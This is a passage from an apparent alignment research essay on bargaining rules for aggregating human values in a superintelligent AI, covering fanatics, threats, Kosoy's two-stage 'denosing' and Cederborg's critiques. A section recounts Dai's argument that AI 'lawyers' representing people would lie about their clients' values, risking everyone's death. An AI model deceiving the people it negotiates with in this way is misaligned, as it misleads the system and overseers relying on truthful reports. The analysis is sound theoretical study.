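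When everyone must consent, reflection has to change the mind of every person who would otherwise refuse. Suppose one person in a million starts out like Bob, or 8,000 people out of eight billion. If their chances of keeping the view are independent, each person's chance must be below about 1 in 11,500 to make it more likely than not that all of them give it up. Hardly any method of changing minds is that reliable. The odds are better if one discovery, such as a moral truth that convinces everyone who understands it, would change all 8,000 together. The commenter's 20% makes most sense as the probability of such a shared change.

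Two people with opposite hatreds can make Dalrymple's requirement of a Pareto improvement impossible to meet from almost any baseline. If failure to agree means extinction, a single person who prefers extinction to everything the others would accept can block agreement. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is nearly as sensitive to a single person whose fanaticism survives reflection, because one fanatic gets the same concession under it as a million who want the same thing.

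Under Nash's rule, reflection can help a great deal without being perfect. Let *f* be the proportion of fanatics who remain, and suppose that they all want the same things, exempt one another and will settle for Concession. With extinction as the disagreement point, rated at 0 by all, the conceded share is *f*. With a randomly chosen dictator, the same maximisation as in the hundred-person case gives

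*t* = 2*f*(1 − *f*) + *f*²(1 + R),

up to a limit of 100%. The table starts from 11%, the lowest survey figure for people who would create hell. That is a very pessimistic starting point, since few of those people want Hell for nearly everyone. The first column of results assumes instead that the remaining fanatics refuse every deal the others would accept.

| Fanatics remaining | Everyone must consent | Nash, from extinction | Nash, from a random dictator (R = 1,000) |
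|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | No agreement | 11% | 100% |
| 1.1% | No agreement | 1.1% | 14% |
| 0.11% | No agreement | 0.11% | 0.3% |
| One in eight billion | No agreement | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The last column falls so quickly because the term containing R depends on the square of *f*. If reflection changes the minds of nine in ten fanatics, the concessions people make out of fear of Hell shrink to a hundredth of their original size.

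Reflection could also raise R, because extrapolation applies to the potential victims too. People who fully understood what a superintelligence could do to them might dread it far more than they do now. If reflection cut the share of fanatics from 11% to 0.11% but raised R from a thousand to a million, everyone else would still concede everything.

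## Threats and pretended fanaticism

A sincere fanatic wants the harm itself. If a rule compensates fanatics, other people might pretend to be fanatics to benefit from it. They can threaten harm they would rather not carry out, or lie to the AI about what they value. Some might even adopt new values before the negotiation starts.

### Bargaining with threats

Extinction and the random-dictator point are fixed, so nobody in the negotiation can choose what will happen if it fails. In 1953, Nash extended his theory to cases where the parties can choose. In this model, each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail. The two commitments determine the disagreement point, and Nash's rule then picks the agreement. Each side expects to reach an agreement, so it chooses the threat that will improve its share, even if carrying out that threat would hurt it too.

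Suppose Alice and Bob can share 10 units if they agree, and both get 0 if they don't. They would split the units equally. Then Alice gets a weapon that lowers Bob's payoff by 6 units and her own by 2 if she fires it. If she commits to firing it when talks fail, the disagreement payoffs become −2 for her and −6 for Bob. Agreement is now worth 18 units more in total than disagreement. Splitting that gain equally gives each of them 9 units more than their disagreement payoff, so Alice gets 7 and Bob gets 3 without the weapon being fired.

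In general, a weapon that harms the other side by *h* and its owner by *c* moves (*h* − *c*)/2 units to the owner, so any weapon that hurts the other side more than its owner is worth having. If Alice's weapon could harm Bob by 20 units, she would get 14 units, which is all 10 plus 4 of Bob's own. Bob would end up with −4 and would have been better off never meeting her. Nash's guarantee still holds, because −4 is better for Bob than his disagreement payoff of −20. If both sides had the original weapon, each would get 5 units again, but failed talks would leave each of them at −8.

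Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give a formula for such cases. (Ehud Kalai is also the Kalai of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.) They assume that the two players can pay each other in money that is worth the same to both. If an outcome gives the players *a* and *b*, its cooperative part is (*a + b*)/2 for each of them. Its competitive part is (*a − b*)/2 for the first player and the opposite for the second. The first player's "coco value", short for cooperative-competitive value, is

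½ × the largest possible *a + b*, plus the value of the contest over (*a − b*)/2.

The value of the contest is the most the first player can secure when the second tries to minimize it. Alice gets 5 from the first term. She gets another 2 because firing the weapon would put her 4 units ahead of Bob, and the formula gives her half of that lead. When side payments are possible, Nash's model with threats and its main alternatives all give this same formula.

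Kalai and Kalai illustrate it with two hot-dog sellers, who earn $3 and $1 per customer. The beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80, and sellers at the same place split the customers equally. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most in total, $680, if the first seller stayed at the beach and the second went to the airport. The coco value gives them $440 and $240, so the first seller pays the second $160. The formula treats this ordinary competition the same way as Alice's weapon, even though neither seller has to threaten anything unusual, since both would go to the beach anyway.

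*Cooperative strategic games* (2021) generalizes the coco value from two people to larger groups. For every way of dividing the group into two camps, the method calculates how far each camp could get ahead of the other. Each person's payoff is a weighted average of the results for the camps they belong to. Suppose a hundred people share 500 units, and one of them has a weapon that could make everyone outside their own camp lose 6 units each, at a total cost of 2. That person's share rises from 5 units to about 300, and everyone else's falls from 5 to about 2, because a single threat can extract something from every person it would hurt.

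All this assumes that Alice would fire if Bob refused, even though firing would then cost her 2 units and gain her nothing. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, note that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other indefinitely than in Nash's one-off game. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, placed the threats inside a negotiation with alternating offers and studied a version without commitment. Their results matched those of the standard models only under additional assumptions.

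Pretending to be stubborn helps to solve Alice's problem. In one model of repeated dealings, each rational player begins by imitating a stubborn one. A player who insists on the share that Nash's theory predicts, and keeps carrying out the threat until the other side gives in, can get almost all of that share. If an AI only calculated the negotiation and took Alice's declared threat at face value, she would get her 7 units without having to convince Bob.

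### Removing the reward for threats

The coco value rewards people for inventing worse weapons. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by Diffractor, makes this objection using the example of a torture device that costs its owner nothing to use. If the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the owner can demand $500.

Diffractor traces the problem to an axiom behind the coco value, which requires that a player never lose by gaining an extra option. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If that driver gets a working wheel, the opponent can demand that they sometimes swerve, so the extra option leaves the driver worse off. In the same way, Bob might pay a lot to stop a weapon that Alice could not help firing, but that is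 no reason to pay her when she could choose not to fire it.

Diffractor therefore suggests a disagreement point at which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other side does. Once talks have failed, Alice would lose 2 units by firing and gain nothing, so she would not fire. The disagreement payoffs go back to 0, and each side again gets 5 units. The hot-dog sellers are unaffected, because each of them really would go to the beach.

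Such a pair of choices is called a Nash equilibrium. Diffractor prefers a more general kind, the correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute, but a game often has many of them, and Diffractor knows of no principled way to choose a fair one. Having more than two parties makes the problem harder, because what a group could achieve on its own depends on whether everybody else cooperates, fights or splits into teams.

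One commenter defended threats by appealing to theories in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance instead of one action at a time. If Bob would give in, the best policy for Alice is to fire whenever he refuses. She then collects 7 units without the loss she would suffer by firing. The driver in Chicken could likewise adopt the policy of going straight, with or without a steering wheel. But Bob can choose a policy too, and if he never gives in, Alice gains nothing from her threat. The argument shows that a threat can be rational, but not which agent should give up their policy.

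The same commenter suggested using whatever would really happen if talks broke down, so that everyone would prefer the agreement to a fight. But nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid by agreeing.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from the bargains that rational people would make. He did not want those bargains to reward coercion, so he set a moral limit on the disagreement point. Under his "Lockean proviso", nobody may make another person worse off, except as far as necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves. "Worse off" here means roughly worse off than if the other person did not exist. Alice would be no worse off if she left Bob alone, so she is not allowed to fire, and they split the 10 units equally.

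Gauthier gave two reasons for ruling out threats. First, he thought people would not carry them out because doing so goes against their interests, but elsewhere he assumed that people can bind themselves to act against their interests. His second, better reason was that carrying out a threat hurts both sides, so rational people would agree beforehand not to make any. Someone with a very good weapon might refuse to agree, but an AI's designers could write the proviso into the disagreement point without persuading that person.

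The baseline can still produce strange results. Suppose Big and Little share an island that grows 10 units of fruit but would grow 20 if Big lived there alone. Big could force Little to work for him and claim that he was only making up for the fruit he lost because of Little's presence.

People can also respond to unfair demands without changing the disagreement point. Yudkowsky has described a policy of refusing unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. If Bob considers an equal split fair and Alice offers him 4 of the 10 units, he accepts slightly less than 5 times in 6. On average, Alice gets slightly less than 6 × ⅚ = 5, so she would have done better to offer him half. If she offers 3, he accepts slightly less than 5 times in 7. Under this policy, two people with somewhat different ideas of fairness still reach a deal most of the time, whereas they never would if they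 refused every offer they considered unfair.

If Alice is armed, Bob loses more by following the policy. Suppose she offers him 3 units and fires whenever he refuses. She now loses 2 units when he refuses, so Bob can accept slightly less than 7 times in 9 and still remove her profit. But his expected payoff is only about 1, compared with 3 if he always gave in. The policy helps him only if Alice knows about it beforehand and decides not to threaten him. It would also be frightening in a negotiation where failure means extinction, because refusing one offer in six would give everyone a 17% chance of dying.

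Bob's refusals resemble threats, since they make both sides worse off. They differ from threats only because Bob is holding out for a fair share, so the policy needs a standard of fairness from outside the negotiation.

The researcher Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals, which make threats less harmful without making them less profitable. An AI acting for Bob would adopt an extra, unimportant goal, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a particular size. It would concede as much to prevent the sphere as it would to protect Bob. Alice could then threaten to make the sphere instead of hurting Bob. She would get the same 7 units, and Bob would be unharmed if the talks failed. This works only if she believes the AI cares about the sphere, and if making it is at least as easy for her as hurting Bob.

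Dai once suggested another defence for negotiations that start from a randomly chosen dictator. Each delegate would treat anything worse than that lottery as only as bad as the lottery. Threats to do something far worse would then have no effect. But the delegates would also stop caring about the difference between a bad outcome and a much worse one.

### People who want to carry out the threat

These defences assume that the person making the threat would rather not carry it out. Suppose Alice enjoys hurting Bob, so she gains 2 units from firing instead of losing 2. If talks fail, she gets 2 and Bob gets −6. An agreement is then worth 14 units more than failure, and an equal division of the gain gives Alice 9 units and Bob 1. Diffractor's disagreement point does not help Bob, because firing is Alice's best option once talks have failed.

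Refusing unfair offers can still limit what Alice takes, because she would rather have 5 units than fire. But if hurting Bob were worth 6 units to her, she would fire rather than accept half. A surrogate goal fails completely, because the sphere doesn't satisfy someone who wants to see Bob suffer. Dai's cap on a delegate's losses doesn't help either, because the lottery already includes whatever a sincere fanatic would do as dictator.

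Gauthier's proviso does better because it forbids Alice from hurting Bob for pleasure. Leaving him alone would make her no worse off than she would be in a world without him. But if Bob is a heretic, and Alice hates heretics so much that the existence of an unpunished one is as bad for her as losing 2 units, the proviso allows her to punish him. Doing so would only bring her back to where she would be if he did not exist.

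| Disagreement point | Alice would rather not fire | Alice enjoys firing | Alice cannot bear Bob going unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed threats (Nash, coco) | 7 and 3 | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 |
| Each does what is best for itself | 5 and 5 | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 |
| Gauthier's proviso | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 9 and 1 |

*Units that Alice and Bob receive.*

The sadist and the hater of heretics would make the same choices about Bob in every negotiation with him. In both cases, firing raises Alice's payoff by 2. The two types differ only in how they rate a world in which Bob never existed, which might be hard for an AI to learn. Cederborg's Bob, who thinks it unethical to let heretics go unpunished, probably belongs in the last column.

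### Lying about values

A fixed disagreement point prevents people from choosing threats, but the AI still needs to know what everyone values, and people can lie about that. In the hundred-person case with extinction as the disagreement point, a fanatic who really rates extinction at 0 could raise the conceded share under Nash's rule from 1% to 98% by claiming to rate it at 0.49.

Kosoy recognised that people would have a reason to lie and proposed giving each person a virtual "AI lawyer" to represent them. People would have no reason to deceive their own lawyers, and skilled bargainers would gain no advantage. But Kosoy acknowledged that the lawyers would not produce the ideal bargain either.

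Dai objected that each lawyer would have the same reason to lie as its client. A lawyer could describe tolerable outcomes as worse than death, so that the rule would exclude them and select something better for the client. It would stop exaggerating only when the risk of leaving no acceptable agreement outweighed the gain. So in equilibrium there must be some chance that everyone dies. Dai compared this to an AI race, in which nobody fully accounts for the harm they impose on others.

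Suppose two lawyers divide one unit between their clients, and extinction is worth 0 to both clients. An honest lawyer reports this. A dishonest one claims that anything below 0.6 is worse than death for its client. Under Nash's rule, two honest lawyers get 0.5 each for their clients. A dishonest lawyer facing an honest one gets 0.8 and leaves the other client 0.2. If both lie, no division satisfies both claims, and everyone dies.

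Let *p* be the probability that a lawyer lies. If both lawyers use the same *p*, neither can gain by changing it when lying and honesty pay equally well:

0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6.

Both then lie in 36% of cases, and each client's expected payoff is 0.32 instead of the 0.5 that honesty would bring. (There are also equilibria in which one lawyer always lies and the other always gives way.)

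Dai added that the designers might not let everyone die if talks failed, and that lawyers who knew this would lie more. If failure actually left each client with 0.1, but the rule still measured gains relative to extinction, the chance of lying would rise to 75% and the chance of failure to 56%. Each client's expected payoff would fall to 0.275, so making failure less terrible would leave both clients worse off.

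Kosoy agreed that AI lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and listed some alternatives:

- Use a less powerful AI to scan and upload people's minds, so that the more powerful AI can learn their values by inspection.
- Build perfect lie detectors, though they might not catch people who have deceived themselves.
- Learn people's values from data that predates the incentive to lie, if there is enough of it.
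- Give the AI initial assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies.
- Find a clever set of rules under which honesty pays.

She was doubtful about the last of these, because most such rules rely on money, and many theorems show how little one can achieve without it. Even money does not always help. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai show how an arbitrator could get people to reveal private information and still achieve the coco value, but only if everyone can check the relevant facts afterwards. That is possible for forecasts of the weather or the market, but not for how much somebody enjoys owning a work of art or dreads extinction.

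Older research on Nash's rule is more encouraging. In the tariff example, the country's aversion to risk holds its tariff down to ⅓, but it could get ½ by claiming to be indifferent to risk. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that when two people divide a single good, making this claim is each person's best strategy, whatever the other reports. Both therefore tell the same lie and split the good equally. Joel Sobel found in 1981 that when two people divide several goods, the possible results of mutual lying include those of a competitive market in which both start with equal incomes.

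Lying does limited damage in these models because there is little to lie about. Everyone knows that both people want more of each good and that getting nothing is the worst outcome. They can exaggerate only their feelings about risk or their preference for one good over another. In a negotiation over the whole future, a person could also claim to need another person's suffering, or to prefer extinction to an ordinary life, and either claim can be true of someone.

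People can also lie by pretending to be generous. In an older online discussion about letting AIs bargain for people, one participant imagined wanting 6 units of something and programming an AI to want 12. The AI could then give up 6 units that the person had never wanted, in return for a real concession on something else.

### The only honest lottery

Under random dictatorship, people have no reason to ask for anything but their real favourite. A person's choice matters only if the lottery picks them, and then they get exactly what they asked for.

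Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that very few rules have this property. His theorem covers rules that turn people's rankings of at least three options into a lottery over those options. If honest ranking is the best policy for everyone, whatever the others do, then the rule must be a lottery over very simple rules, each of which either uses only one person's ranking or lets only two options win. If the rule must also never choose one option when everybody prefers another, it must be a random dictatorship, in which each person has a fixed chance of deciding the outcome. Aanund Hylland later obtained a similar result for rules in which people report utilities instead of rankings.

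The theorem explains much of the appeal of random dictatorship, but securing honesty this way has a serious drawback. For example, a random dictatorship would never choose Jenny's compromise between utilitarianism and common-sense morality, because neither theory ranks it first.

Bargaining from the random-dictator point can recover such compromises, but it again gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the hundredth person in the hundred-person case is merely greedy, and values Concession at 0.5 and both Plenty and Hell at 0. If they honestly say they would choose Concession as dictator, the conceded share is 1%. If they pretend to be a fanatic who would choose Hell, and R is 1,000, the share rises to 12% under Nash's rule and 92% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The lie carries little risk, because some agreement always exists and the AI never has to hold the lottery.

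Ordinary people can defend themselves with a lie of their own. If one of them claims a harm ratio of 2 instead of 1,000, that person's floor rises to 0.97. If everyone must consent, no agreement can then concede more than 3%, and Nash's rule concedes about 2.5%. People gain by saying that mediocre lives are worse than death if the disagreement point is extinction, but by hiding how much they fear Hell if it is a random dictator. An AI that knew which disagreement point its designers had chosen could at least predict which way people would lie.

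### Becoming a fanatic for gain

People couldn't lie about their values to an AI that read them directly, but they could still change those values beforehand. Alice might find a way to alter her own mind so that she really enjoyed hurting Bob. Under Diffractor's disagreement point, which ignores insincere threats, this would raise her share from 5 units to 9. With committed threats, it would raise her share only from 7 to 9, so ignoring insincere threats gives people a stronger incentive to change their values in this way.

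The commenter who defended threats noticed a version of this problem. If the disagreement point depends on what each side would really do, people have an extra reason to change their preferences before the bargaining starts. The commenter thought this objection was not very strong, because nothing else in the scheme makes people report their preferences honestly either. In the older discussion about bargaining AIs, another participant pointed out that people who rewrite their own preferences might later regret the change, but need not care about that when they decide.

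Changing other people's values could be even more effective. Suppose a movement wants Concession, its members would choose Hell as dictators, and R is 1,000. Under Nash's rule, with a random dictator as the disagreement point, the conceded share is 12% when the movement has 1% of the population, 44% at 2%, and 96% at 3%. Each new convert makes Hell more likely in the lottery and adds a factor to the Nash product. If the disagreement point were instead extinction, which everyone rates at 0, the conceded share would only equal the movement's share of the population, so recruiting would gain the movement much less.

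Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which ignores the size of a camp, recruiting more people to the same demand would gain the movement nothing.

Designers could use the values that people held before a cutoff date. Kosoy's idea of learning from older data would do this if the data came from before people expected such a negotiation. A cutoff would not remove hatred that governments and religious movements had been teaching for generations without any thought of an AI.

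Extrapolation might help with people who had changed themselves to get a larger share. If Alice took up her hatred only for that reason and would be glad to lose it afterwards, it is no more part of her volition than Fred's murder plan was part of his. But she could anticipate this and change herself so thoroughly that she would want to keep the hatred. Extrapolation also wouldn't remove the hatred of a child brought up to hate heretics on these grounds, because the child never chose it as a tactic.

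## Leaving out preferences about other people

Most defences against threats and lies don't work against sincere hatred, and reflection may not remove it. Designers could still leave out people's preferences about one another. Unlike removing outliers, this would keep everyone in the bargain. But the AI would then have to examine where people's payoffs come from, which ordinary bargaining rules never require.

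The economist Amartya Sen thought that any theory of social welfare should leave out preferences about other people. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells his example of two policies that each help one person and harm another. Under the first, the government taxes the richer person and gives the money to the poorer one. Under the second, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. If both policies lead to the same payoffs, they are equally good under any theory that considers only payoffs.

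### Which preferences to exclude

The economist John Harsanyi defended a utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, he counted only a person's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with the greatest care. He also excluded any true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. A malicious person would still belong to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". Harsanyi argued that our duties to others rest on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice.

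The philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further. He distinguished preferences about what we get ourselves, which he called personal, from preferences about what others get, which he called external. In his example, a white applicant may favour a whites-only law school because it improves his own chances, or because he despises black people. Dworkin would count only the first preference. He would also exclude friendly external preferences, because nobody's prospects should depend on how well liked they are. Suppose Alice and Bob would gain equally from getting a job, and ten of Alice's friends would each gain a fifth as much if she got it. A sum of utilities then favours Alice by 3 to 1.

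Dworkin called this double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, but defends the exclusion because a method that gives everyone equal concern should not serve preferences that deny some people that concern. Harsanyi originally kept altruistic preferences, but later accepted Dworkin's view that they should be excluded too.

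Hart's objection is more serious for a bargain than for a sum. The appeal of a bargain is that everyone would accept the result, but people whose strongest wishes the AI ignores may not.

Giving hateful preferences less weight would not solve the problem, because a larger crowd can make up for the reduction. Under Nash's rule, a million haters took away 90% of one person's good life. If the AI counted the haters' satisfaction at a hundredth of its value, a million of them would take nothing from that person, but a hundred million would again take 90%.

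### Kosoy's two-stage procedure

Kosoy's procedure leaves out people's preferences about one another's experiences in a first round of bargaining and restores them in a second. Let *xᵢ* be everything that person *i* experiences, *x₋ᵢ* everything that the other people in the bargain experience, and *y* everything else that people care about but nobody can observe directly. Person *i*'s utility is *uᵢ*(*xᵢ*, *x₋ᵢ*, *y*). An operator *Dᵢ* changes this function by imagining that everyone else's experiences are whatever person *i* would like best:

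(*Dᵢuᵢ*)(*xᵢ*, *x₋ᵢ*, *y*) = the maximum of *uᵢ*(*xᵢ*, *x′*, *y*) over all possible *x′*.

Kosoy calls this "denosing", because it removes nosy preferences. The AI then proceeds in three steps:

1. It finds the agreement people would reach with the modified utilities *Dᵢuᵢ* if failure meant that everyone died.
2. It calculates what this agreement is worth to each person by their real utility *uᵢ*. These payoffs become the new disagreement point, *d¹*.
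3. It bargains again from *d¹*, this time with the real utilities, and carries out the result.

The first round favours private utopias, because each person's modified utility depends only on their own experiences and on *y*. The second round allows trades between them. Suppose Alice's and Bob's utopias each contain a feature that raises its owner's utility by 0.01 and lowers the other person's by 0.1. Let each person's utility be 1 when their own feature is present and the other's is absent. Each then has 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if both features stay and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if both are removed, so they agree to remove both.

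The procedure fully protects the hated person in the earlier example. In the first round, the haters' modified utilities are the same whether that person thrives or suffers, so nothing counts against giving them a good life. In the second round, that life is the person's disagreement payoff, so they can reject anything worse.

In the hundred-person case, suppose the fanatic cares only about what the other 99 experience. The modified utility is calculated as if those people were in Hell, whatever happens to them, so the fanatic's score is always 1. The other 99 want Plenty, so Plenty wins the first round. In the second round, any move towards Concession or Hell would make them worse off, so Plenty is also the final result. The harm ratio R no longer matters, because the fanatic cannot use Hell to obtain anything.

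The fanatic also can't gain by preferring extinction. Under Nash's rule, a fanatic who rated extinction at 0.4 got a conceded share of 80.2%, and one who rated it above 0.5 caused everyone to die. With two rounds, both fanatics get Plenty. The procedure also settles the earlier dispute between a fanatic who demanded at least a 0.5% chance of Hell and an altruist who would accept at most 0.1%. Everyone gets Plenty, and the designers don't have to remove either person.

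The second round always has at least one possible agreement, because the AI could carry out the result of the first round. By contrast, Gregg and Jeff's opposite hatreds ruled out every improvement on a world without superintelligence. The first round also always has a possible agreement if extinction is an available outcome, but that agreement might be extinction.

Leaving out these preferences means that Kosoy's original guarantee no longer holds for everyone. Plenty is worth 0 to the fanatic who rates extinction at 0.4, so that fanatic considers it worse than everyone dying. Many people would accept this, but Kosoy also wanted an agreement that key stakeholders could accept. A head of state with such values might prefer an AI race to the agreement.

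Kosoy's description leaves open whether the modified utilities also apply to extinction, which can matter a great deal to people who love others. Suppose a mother and a hermit divide one unit of something. The hermit's payoff is his share. The mother's is her share plus 2 if her child thrives, and both rate everyone's death at 0. In the first round, the AI imagines that her child thrives. If it compares this with her real rating of extinction, Nash's rule maximises (*m* + 2)(1 − *m*), where *m* is her share, and gives her nothing. She gets nothing even if her child is miserable, because the AI still credits her with the 2. If it also imagines the child thriving when it rates extinction, the 2 cancels out and each gets half.

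The second version seems much fairer, but it creates a technical problem with the fanatic. Someone who cares only about other people's suffering would rate every outcome the same, including extinction. Their gain would be zero under any agreement, which would make the Nash product zero too. The designers would have to leave such a person's factor out of the first round.

### Cederborg's rule

Cederborg proposes a different fix in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The AI should consider a preference about a person only if the preference counts as concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of the AI considering it. In Cederborg's parliament, the fanatics' delegates could then no longer vote for the maximum punishment, so the heretics would have no reason to accept a lesser one.

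If the fanatic in the hundred-person case likes Concession only because it deprives the other 99, the rule removes this preference as well as the wish for Hell, and the result is Plenty. If the fanatic likes Concession for what they personally get from it, they count as merely greedy. With a random dictator as the disagreement point, the conceded share under Nash's rule is then 1%, however bad Hell is.

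Cederborg's rule is closer to Harsanyi's original view because it keeps benevolent preferences, whereas Kosoy's first round removes all preferences about other people's experiences, which is closer to Dworkin's view. The difference matters when people compete for something scarce. Suppose a famous singer and an unknown person divide one unit, and a million admirers would each gain 0.00001 if the singer got all of it. If the admirers' lives are otherwise good and failure means extinction, Nash's rule gives the unknown person about 9%. Cederborg's rule allows this because the admirers care about the singer and have nothing against the other person. Under Kosoy's procedure, the first round splits the unit equally, and the unknown person can refuse anything worse in the second round.

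Cederborg also argues more broadly, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, that no AI that does what a group wants can give each member meaningful influence over which preferences about that member the AI adopts. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Billions of other people want the AI to change him so that he stops liking it. They agree about everything else, all feel equally strongly, and have no views about autonomy or about whether the group should get its way. Cederborg says that any AI that serves the group must change Dave, while any AI that gives Dave a say over such preferences must leave him alone.

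Cederborg compares a group to a person and its members to the person's cells to explain why people expect a group's wishes to be safe for its members. A person named Gregg, for example, might want the AI to upload his mind to a computer and then destroy his body. Serving Gregg would kill all his cells, and nobody would call that a mistake in working out what he wants. Serving a group may likewise be terrible for someone in it. But unlike Gregg, who has wishes before anyone extrapolates them, a group that disagrees has no single will until somebody chooses a method for combining its members' wishes.

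The bargaining rules give different results in Dave's case. Suppose failure to agree means extinction, a good life is worth 1 to everyone, and changing Dave would add 0.01 for each of the others and subtract 0.01 for him.

- Nash's rule changes him for certain.
- Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives just under a 50% chance of changing him.
- The egalitarian rule leaves him alone, because he is the worst-off person if he loses anything.
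- Kosoy's procedure leaves him alone in the first round and changes him in the second only if the others offer him enough in return.

An AI that followed Kosoy's procedure would take everyone's preferences into account, but it would not be serving the group by Cederborg's definition. His argument therefore applies to methods that let other people's wishes for Dave outweigh Dave's own without his consent, not to all bargaining. Cederborg also describes giving people influence over which wishes about them the AI adopts as necessary for safety, but not sufficient.

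### A copy of someone suffering

A commenter on Kosoy's procedure imagined a person who wants to experience, in every detail, a copy of someone else suffering. The operator leaves this wish in place because it is about the person's own experiences. If the first round grants it, the copied person starts the second round from a world that contains the copy. They may be horrified, but they can only offer something in return for its removal.

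The AI could instead treat the copy as the original person and protect its interests. But someone who wanted to experience Hitler suffering might then have to experience Hitler getting what he most wanted.

Kosoy hoped to solve this with a theory she was developing of how an agent can reason about the physical world it is part of. A new operator would treat both running and examining other people's minds as outside the person's concern. A wish to see someone suffer would then count as satisfied by almost any experience, because under the operator, anything could be interpreted as a simulation of that person. She was cautiously optimistic, but said the theory had another, bigger unsolved problem.

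The commenter doubted that the operator could catch wishes that identify the victim indirectly. For example, a person might want to see someone suffer in circumstances that are strong evidence that the victim is real. If the operator stopped people from specifying such circumstances, it might also stop them from describing shared experiences that everybody wanted. This restriction would affect only the first round, because the second uses people's real utilities.

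Cederborg's rule handles the simplest case well. The AI ignores the wish because it is about the copied person, who would not approve. The commenter also raised the case of someone who wants to wake up tomorrow as their suffering enemy. It's less clear what the rule should do here, because that person might sincerely regard the wish as being about their own future. The designers would need a theory of personal identity to decide who has to approve.

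### Parents, children and altruists

Excluding all external preferences looks odd in the case of parents. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, points out that parents who make great sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and that their own pleasure in helping is secondary. He adds that people want real success and real love, and would not choose to live in "a fool's paradise". Kosoy's first round nevertheless rates each parent's situation as though their children had the lives the parent would choose for them.

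The second round of Kosoy's procedure can correct much of this. A mother who wants her daughter to have part of her share can give it to her if the daughter accepts, and both are then better off by their own values. Altruists can help strangers in the same way.

Leaving out preferences about other people works less well when parents and children disagree about what is good for the child. A four-year-old might want to live on sweets and never learn to read. If the child is a party to the bargain, the parents' objections don't count in the first round. Extrapolating the child's wishes might help, but the child might become any of many different adults. Under Cederborg's rule, the parents' concern counts from the beginning.

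This becomes a weakness when the child is an adult. A father who believes that his son's soul is in danger may sincerely want the AI to make the son's life miserable until he returns to the faith. That looks like concern for the son's well-being, and if concern alone is enough, the son's disapproval does not matter. Cederborg thinks his rule works under any common-sense reading of its terms. Most people would probably reject the father's idea of concern, but the designers would still have to decide what counts as concern.

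Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy could help. It holds that a person's own wants are the only ultimate test of what is good or bad for them. The father's plan would then count as concern only if his son's true preferences supported it. The first half of Cederborg's rule would become almost the same as the second, and the rule would give less protection to small children, whose true preferences are hard to determine.

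### Preferences that mention nobody

Some people want sinners to suffer without having anyone in particular in mind. Kosoy's operator removes this preference because it depends on other people's experiences, however those people are described. Cederborg's rule removes it only if the AI recognises that a wish about sinners is also about Steve.

Neither method removes a preference that concerns no person. Intef and Ahmose each wanted the AI to rebuild a different temple from the same stones. The position of the stones is part of *y*, so the first round of Kosoy's procedure still counts these wishes. If each man would rather everyone died than see his temple neglected, extinction is the only outcome they both accept.

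Cederborg's Bob may be similar. If he objects to the heretics' comfort, the operator removes his objection. But if he objects because the AI has neglected its duty, his objection is about the AI's conduct, which probably belongs to *y*. The AI could not then satisfy him by imagining that the heretics are in pain, because he would still know that it had failed to punish them.

Kosoy suggested "amplified denosing" for such people. The AI would assume that *y* is also whatever the person would like, so their modified utility would depend only on their own experiences. The commenter pointed out that the AI cannot do this for everyone, because nothing would then determine *y*. So the designers again have to decide which people's views are too extreme to count in full.

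The operator could also fail to remove a wish for an AI to create and torment new minds, because those minds are not parties to the bargain.

### Sen's theorem

Protecting people's control over their own lives can conflict with efficiency, as Sen proved in 1970 in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. His theorem concerns rules that rank outcomes for any set of individual preferences without creating cycles, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A. No such rule can both follow every unanimous preference and give at least two people the final say over one personal matter each.

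Suppose there is one copy of a book that Alice finds obscene. She would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let Bob enjoy it. Bob would like to read it, but would enjoy it even more if Alice had to. We can give them these payoffs:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 2 | 0 |
| Alice reads it | 1 | 2 |
| Bob reads it | 0 | 1 |

If Alice decides whether she reads the book, nobody reading it ranks above Alice reading it. If Bob decides whether he reads it, Bob reading it ranks above nobody reading it. So Bob reading it should rank above Alice reading it, but both would rather Alice read it than Bob.

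Sen concluded that the Pareto principle, which says to follow unanimous preferences, is unacceptable as a universal rule. By contrast, the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell used a related result to argue that we should reject any idea of fairness that depends on more than people's utilities, because following it would sometimes make everyone worse off. Chang takes a middle position, in which people have rights over their own lives but may waive those rights.

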